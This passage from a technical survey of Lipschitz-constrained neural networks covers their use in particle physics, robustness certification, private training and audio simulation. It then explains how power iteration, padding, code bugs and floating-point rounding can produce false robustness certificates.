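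The physicists want protection against calibration drift and inaccurate simulations, not against attackers. They choose each network's Lipschitz bound to match the detector's resolution, so that small measurement errors can't change the score much. The networks are also monotonic, meaning that the score never falls when certain inputs rise, such as a particle's momentum across the beam. In the design by Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2023) that LHCb adopted, the Lipschitz bound makes this easy to guarantee:

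$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda\sum_{i \in M} x_i.$$

Here $M$ is the set of monotonic inputs, and $g$ is a network whose slope in any single input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda x_i$ raises the slope in $x_i$ to between 0 and $2\lambda$. The design limits the size of the weights without making them orthogonal.

On a simulated decay absent from training, the two-track network kept more of the particles that had flown unusually far than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Lipschitz bound from that of monotonicity. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) confirms that the trigger uses these networks in the collider's third run, and that they perform better than the decision trees used in the second. In 2023, Delaney and colleagues were investigating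 further uses, such as reconstructing tracks and identifying electrons and muons.

### Demonstrations in other fields

After training, Lipschitz certificates can be much faster to compute than randomized smoothing certificates. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), randomized smoothing took about 600 times as long per image to match the certified performance of a Lipschitz-constrained DeepLabV3.

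Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise must be large enough to hide the longest gradient that one example could produce, so the standard method, DP-SGD, computes each example's gradient separately and clips (shortens) any that exceed a limit. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) instead used Lipschitz networks to bound the gradients in advance, and released a software package called lip-dp.

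The bound follows from backpropagation. If a dense layer receives $h$ and the gradient at its output is $g$, the gradient for its weights is $gh^\top$, with norm $\|g\|\,\|h\|$. In a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers that map zero to zero, $\|h\|$ is at most the norm of the network's input, and $\|g\|$ is at most the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the scores. If these norms are at most 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, each example's weight gradient has norm at most $\sqrt{2}$. The noise must be scaled to this limit even if the actual gradients are much smaller, so layers that preserve gradient norm should lose less of the training signal in the noise.

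Audio engineers use a Lipschitz bound to keep a simulation stable. *Stable Differentiable Modal Synthesis for Learning Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) cites work by Massi, Manino and Bernardini (2024), who model circuits with several nonlinear components, such as diodes. A small network represents each component, and the simulator repeatedly updates the signals between them until they are consistent. As with inverting a residual block, these updates might never converge if a network is too steep. Bounding the networks' Lipschitz constants guarantees convergence.

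## Errors that void the guarantee

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem about real numbers, but a trained network is a program that stores numbers with limited precision and stops each iterative computation after a fixed number of steps. A certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, so if the computed $L$ is too low, the radius is too large and the proof no longer applies to it.

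Overestimating a Lipschitz constant leaves the certificate valid but makes its radius smaller than necessary. For example, Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had given the Lipschitz constants of softmax and the sigmoid as 1, whereas the true values are 1/2 and 1/4.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The power method estimates the spectral norm of $W$ as $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$, where $v$ is its current vector. No vector gives a ratio above $\|W\|$, so the estimate is too low until the method converges. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that it may never converge if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

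Power iteration can converge slowly in nearly orthogonal layers. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs has one singular value of 1.05 and 999 equal to 1. A random starting vector has only about a thousandth of its squared length along the stretched direction. The estimate of the largest singular value is still 1.0004 after 10 steps and reaches 1.047 after 50.

Suppose a network has 20 layers, each with a norm of 1.05, but its developers take each norm as 1. The product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is $1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$ instead of 1. An image with a margin of 0.5 then appears to have a certified radius of 0.354, but the correct bound supports only 0.133. A test at the usual radius of 0.141 would wrongly count the image as certified.

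### Gram iteration bounds the norm from above

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for convolutions in 2023, starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then repeatedly replaces the matrix with its product with its own transpose:

$$W_0 = W, \qquad W_{k+1} = W_k^\top W_k, \qquad \|W\| \le \|W_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

Each round squares the singular values, so the largest one accounts for more and more of the Frobenius norm. For the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose spectral norm is 1.618, the bound is 1.732 at the start, 1.627 after one round and 1.6181 after two.

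The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. For a 1,000 by 1,000 orthogonal matrix, the Frobenius norm is about 32 times the spectral norm, but after 12 rounds the bound is only 0.08% too high. Over 20 layers, this error reduces the certified radius by less than 2%.

Gram iteration is better suited to a final check than to every training step because it multiplies whole matrices, whereas the power method only multiplies a matrix by a vector. The check must also account for Gram iteration's own rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which took 19 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead ran the matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven allowance for rounding. This took 19.5 seconds and matched the exact method's bounds to about ten digits.

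### Iterations and series that stop early

Unlike a Björck–Bowie iteration that stops early, a truncated exponential can stretch distances, but its error has a known limit. If $A$ is skew-symmetric with spectral norm $a$, stopping the series after the power $p$ gives an error of at most

$$\frac{a^{p+1}}{(p+1)!}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $p = 5$, this is 1/720, or 0.14%. Twenty such layers could stretch a distance by at most 2.8%, and dividing the certified radius by 1.028 would account for this.

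Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, criticized earlier orthogonal convolutions for giving no guarantees about their approximations. Even a known limit depends on a correct value of $a$, however. Orthogonium's exponential for dense layers rescales $A$ with the power method, so an underestimate there invalidates the limit as well. Its version of SOC rescales with AOL, which never underestimates the norm. (LipNeXt also truncates an exponential, but it restores orthogonality after every pass through the data.)

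### When the padding differs from the proof

Boissin and colleagues point out that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding, while the published code pads with zeros. They say the effect on the layer's Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

The mismatch is harmless in the original SOC code. SOC's filter gives opposite weights to the two directions between any pair of pixels, so its matrix is skew-symmetric. Zero padding only removes the connections that wrap around the edges, in matching pairs, so the matrix stays skew-symmetric and its exponential is still orthogonal.

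If the program instead merges the series into one large filter and then pads with zeros, the layer is no longer orthogonal, because some of the signal is lost at the edges. It is still 1-Lipschitz, apart from the truncation error.

Padding that copies pixels is more dangerous. Suppose a filter shifts the signal $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ to the right and fills the gap with the nearest pixel, which gives $(x_1, x_1, x_2, x_3)$. A change to $x_1$ appears twice, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{2}$, even though the filter is orthogonal. According to DEEL's *convolutions* documentation page, Orthogonium's main convolution uses circular padding by default, but users can choose another mode.

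### Testing individual layers

Orthogonium's tests build the full matrix of each convolution for 8 by 8 images and compute all its singular values. They cover many combinations of filter size, stride, groups and dilation, with a tolerance between 0.0001 and 0.005, depending on the method. Over 20 layers, a tolerance of 0.005 allows the distance between two inputs to grow by about 10%.

The images have to be small because the computation grows with the cube of the matrix size. Going from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 pixels would multiply it by about 4,000. But a small test can miss an error that appears on larger images. The filter $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ passes the test on a circular signal of length 4, yet it stretches some patterns on long signals by up to 33%. Images at least $2k-1$ pixels wide rule out such errors for filters of width $k$ that move one pixel at a time. An 8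 by 8 image is therefore large enough for 3 by 3 filters but one pixel too narrow for 5 by 5.

For activations and residual blocks, the developers compute the Jacobian at random inputs and check its singular values. They test residual blocks before and after ten training steps. Bugs usually show up within three seconds on a laptop GPU. The test covers only the inputs it samples and cannot detect jumps in a layer's output. Suppose a faulty MaxMin swaps two numbers only when the second exceeds the first by more than 1. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix on both sides of that threshold, so the layer passes. But it leaves $(0, 0.999)$ unchanged and turns $(0, 1.001)$ into $(1.001, 0)$, so inputs 0.002 apart produce outputs about 1.4 apart.

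### The Householder activation

Boissin and colleagues report that their tests revealed a missing factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the published Householder activation, which made it $\sqrt{2}$-Lipschitz.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines the activation as a fold with no extra scaling, so the published formula does not have this error. The fold has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it is continuous and preserves length on both sides.

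The factor doesn't seem necessary in the code either. The source code on the *activations* page of DEEL, the research project behind Orthogonium, computes the same fold and then divides the result by $\sqrt{2}$. At the default angle, the fold turns $(3, -1)$ into $(-1, 3)$, which has the same length, and the division then shortens it by 29%. DEEL's older library, deel-lip, also includes this activation. Its documentation credits the original code and mentions no correction. The original code may have contained some other error, but there is no sign of one in the corrected version.

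The added factor therefore looks like the real mistake. It doesn't invalidate any certificate, because a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 0.71 is still 1-Lipschitz. But ten such activations would shrink the gradient to 3% of its length, which the activation was designed to preserve.

### False certificates from GloRo's code

Tobler and colleagues found more serious errors in the reference code for GloRo, the method that adds a "not certified" class. They reported two bugs to its developers.

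The first bug is in the power method. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length whenever it rescales the vector to length 1. If a layer's weights are very small, this constant outweighs the actual length, and the estimate of the layer's norm is too low. In a small example with a true norm of 0.00001, the code computed 0.0000094.

Someone who controls the weights can make this error far larger. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with no robustness training and rescaled its weights, leaving its predictions and true Lipschitz bound essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

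The second bug concerns ties. When the code computes the score of the "not certified" class, it should leave out only the winning class, but it leaves out every class that ties with the winner. If all the scores are equal, nothing remains to compare, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. The radius should be zero, because such an input lies on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

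Rounding can also void the guarantee. For weights near $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero, so the code certifies every input.

Their replacement is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny verified that the code's Lipschitz bounds are never too low and that every certificate follows from them. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. Once the bounds are computed, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, so it doesn't yet support the convolutional networks that score highest on the benchmarks.

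Rounding can also enlarge a radius in the last step, when the program computes the certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that such errors, sometimes as small as the 13th decimal place, invalidate the guarantees of a wide range of certification programs. The paper proposes using interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound at every step, then reporting the lower bound of the final radius.

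### Rounding inside the network

A certifier that computes everything exactly can still be wrong about the network, because the network runs in floating point. In real arithmetic, adding 1,000,000 to a number and then subtracting 1,000,000 returns the original number. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the same steps turn 0.2812 into 0.25 and 0.2813 into 0.3125. Two inputs 0.0001 apart produce outputs 0.0625 apart, 625 times the original distance. Inputs closer to the rounding threshold would give a larger factor, so the program has no useful Lipschitz constant.

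Murray tested whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to absorb such errors and found that they are not always. He found false certificates for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, which are at least 70,000 times larger, his search found none among the test images.

He then altered the networks by adding a large constant inside each one and cancelling it in the next layer, as in the example above. The certificates were still valid in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic his search disproved 24 of them for the MNIST network, 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, all at the standard radii. The altered networks lost less than two points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

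Murray corrects for rounding errors by subtracting an allowance from the margin. The allowance covers the error at the image itself and the largest possible error at any other input within the radius. A developer can reduce the allowance before deployment by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the results differ. The table shows the share of test images that each method certifies, including misclassified ones.

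| Dataset | Radius | GloRo's code | Verified certifier | With rounding allowance | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

GloRo's code and the verified certifier nearly agree, so the bugs made little difference for networks trained normally. The rounding allowance matters much more on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are about 200 times as long as the certified radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost only about one point on a handwriting dataset whose images were 35 times as long as the radius.

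Murray's method rejected every false certificate he had found. It takes a few milliseconds per image, but it certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point, and his program supports only dense ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the program.

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, an even coarser format. Murray's program rejects any layer where the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is at least 1, which in bfloat16 means any layer with 256 or more inputs. Many chips reduce the error by adding up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, but his analysis doesn't model this yet. It therefore can't confirm LipNeXt's certificates for a network running in bfloat16, though it gives no evidence that they are false.

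### Which applications can tolerate an error

A robustness certificate is invalid if it is computed with a Lipschitz constant smaller than the network's true one, even if no attacker ever exploits the error. Developers can repair the certificate after training by computing a correct upper bound on the constant, which makes the certified radii smaller.

A GAN critic rarely needs such a repair, because its exact Lipschitz constant is unimportant. Small errors are usually harmless in recurrent networks too, but they can compound over many steps. If every step stretches the state by 0.01%, the state grows by 8% over 784 steps. At 0.5% per step, it could grow 50-fold.

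An invertible residual network has some room for error if its target constant is well below 1. If the target is 0.9 but the true constant is 0.99, the network is still invertible, but reducing the inversion error a thousandfold could take nearly 700 steps instead of 66. If the true constant is 1 or more, the network is no longer guaranteed to be invertible.

Errors are harder to correct in private training without clipping. If the gradient bound is too low, training adds too little noise, and the finished model may reveal more about individual people than its developers promised. They can retrain it with the correct bound, but they can't withdraw information that a released model has already revealed.
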